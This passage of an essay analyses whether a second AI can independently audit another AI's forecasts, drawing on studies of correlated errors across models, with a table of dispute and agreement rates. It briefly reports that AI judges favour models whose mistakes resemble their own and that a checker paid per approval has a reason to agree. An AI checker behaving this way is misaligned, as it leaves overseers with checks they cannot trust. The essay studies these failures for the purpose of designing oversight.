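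AIs' deviation scores are not always strongly correlated. In a test with 62 tasks, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the scores of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. An auditor would have to measure the correlation for the particular AIs and the kind of question involved.

### Shared errors in forecasts

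For forecasts, shared mistakes are harder to separate from shared bad luck. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. If two forecasters both correctly gave every event a 30% chance, their errors would have a correlation of 1, although neither had made a mistake.

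The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, which suggests an upper limit on how unpredictable the events were. Removing that much shared variance from the AIs' errors roughly corrects for this unpredictability and leaves a correlation of about 0.5, so the three AIs would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent forecasters. All three also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts can't remove that bias. These are old models that couldn't search for news, and some had probably seen the answers to some questions in training.

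Rerunning one AI is an even weaker substitute for an outside team. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of their GPT-5.1 forecaster, its Brier score improved only from 0.152 to 0.142. Averaging removed most of the random variation between runs but left every mistake the runs shared.

An AI that makes different mistakes from the others can help a team of forecasters more than a slightly more accurate one. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best team of five forecasts from a pool of five models, using 113 Metaculus questions. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model, but leaving it out lowered the team's score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because the two gave similar forecasts. The researchers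 chose and scored the teams on the same questions and gave no confidence intervals, so the size of Grok's contribution is uncertain.

A large team of bots can forecast worse than a small one. In the FutureEval tournament of summer 2026, the team of the ten best bots almost matched the professional forecasters, but every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the top ten. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 53% when the professionals gave it 60%. Wilson and Bash explain that in an earlier tournament, Metaculus used the median of a team's forecasts on yes-or-no questions. The bots' errors clearly didn't cancel out, because the median of 274 would have been very accurate if most bots had been as likely to guess too high as too low on each question, independently of one another.

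The result doesn't show why. Many of the weaker bots may have used the same outdated model, missed the same news or made forecasts too close to 50%. It is also little evidence of whether the ten best bots share errors, which an auditor choosing a rival AI needs to know. To find out, Metaculus could compare teams of different sizes made up of equally accurate bots.

### When the two AIs disagree

Consider an auditor who uses a second AI to check yes-or-no answers from a first AI that is wrong 10% of the time. If the two AIs are wrong with probabilities a and b, and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong with probability

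ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

The table applies this to four possible checkers. The correlation for a copy comes from the small models described below. The figures for the rival and the weaker model come from Hossain and colleagues' test, with the rival's error rate rounded.

| Second AI | Its error rate | Error correlation | Share of the first AI's errors it disputes | Share of disputes where the first AI is wrong | First AI's error rate when they agree |
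|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good and independent | 10% | 0 | 90% | 50% | 1.2% |
| Equally good, from another company | 10% | 0.42 | 52% | 50% | 5.3% |
| Copy of the first AI | 10% | 0.70 | 27% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Weaker open model | 34% | 0.07 | 56% | 16% | 6.8% |

A rival company's AI would be a useful check because its agreement would roughly halve the risk of error. But it would miss almost half of the first AI's mistakes, and when the two disagreed, the auditor could do no better than chance at picking the right answer. A weaker model, whose errors are nearly independent of the first AI's, would dispute slightly more of the mistakes than the rival would. But it would also dispute a third of all the answers, and the first AI would be right in five out of six of those disputes. If the first AI were superhuman, every available checker would be weaker, so the first AI would be right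 in most disputes.

When two AIs give different numbers for the same quantity, at least one of them is wrong. If one forecasts that a tax cut will create 30,000 jobs and the other forecasts 120,000, at least one is off by 45,000 or more. The auditor can then compare the data and documents they used. For example, an AI that took Uzbekistan's GDP from the World Bank would have produced a different climate forecast from one that used the Potsdam file, and a person could have traced the difference to a few lines of data. If both AIs used the same evidence but weighed it differently, the auditor could have them debate, though debate has weaknesses for judgements of likelihood.

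Sometimes the auditor doesn't need to know which AI is right. If the tax cut is worth its cost at 30,000 jobs, it is also worth it at 120,000. If it is worth its cost only above 80,000 jobs, the minister at least learns that the decision depends on which forecast is right.

### What would make a second AI independent?

Hiring a different company is the easiest step, but Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that it achieves little by itself. Companies train their models on much of the same text, and some train them on the output of other models. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit that attributes dependence between model families to these practices and to similarities in how companies train models to behave well. Two AIs that had both read about the Potsdam study could agree on 19% because they shared a source, just as Munnell, Barro and Darby all relied on Feldstein's faulty series.

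Later training on which answers people prefer can also make models' errors more correlated. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the same models before and after this training. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the training raised the error correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75. In a separate test with smaller models, ten copies of one model had a correlation of 0.70, which made them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, while different models had a correlation of 0.40. The questions were about popular misconceptions rather than future events, so the correlations for forecasts may be lower.

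The two AIs also need separate sources. If both search the web, they may find the same mistaken article. If both copy a market price, as Good Judgment suspects some AI forecasters do, they will agree almost perfectly even though neither has checked anything.

If the forecaster's developer pays the company running the second AI for each approval, that company has a reason to agree, while a competitor would have a reason to find fault. The auditor should pay a fixed fee and ask the second AI for its own forecast, not its opinion of the first AI's forecast. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. Alizadeh and colleagues found that subtle wording in the instructions could push AI agents towards an analysis that confirmed the published result.

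Auditors can partly verify that the two AIs are independent by reading the contracts, logging the searches and keeping each forecast sealed until both are finished. They usually can't inspect a closed model's training data, so they would have to infer the rest by giving both AIs questions with known answers and counting shared mistakes. Almost all models are prone to some of the same wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this by using other models to estimate how often two models would give the same wrong answer anyway.

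Such a test needs many questions, because good forecasters make few serious mistakes. With 400 pairs of responses, Hossain and colleagues' estimate of 0.56 still had a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.68. The result also may not apply to the forecast being audited. Two AIs could make different mistakes about next month's elections but the same mistake about a carbon price in 2040, if both rely on the same few studies.

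A government could pay for a forecaster trained from scratch on different documents and with different methods. That would probably reduce shared errors, but a forecaster trained on less text might also be less accurate, and the auditor would again have to deal with a weaker model's false alarms.

### The comparison with rival economic models

Governments have long checked rival models against one another. The climate-economics model FUND put the social cost of carbon far below the official US figure, which was based on FUND and two other models. The gap didn't show which model was right. But people had written FUND's equations, so Ackerman and Munitz could trace the low estimate to an assumption about crops, and officials could then ask plant scientists about it. An auditor comparing two AI forecasts of the same cost would also see a gap without knowing which forecast was right, but would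 have no equations to examine.

Rival economic models share errors too, since the economists who build them read the same research and often use the same data. But when the shared data are faulty, as Feldstein's series was, an outsider can find the error by rebuilding the data. If two AIs have learned the same false belief from millions of documents, an outsider may have no single series to rebuild.
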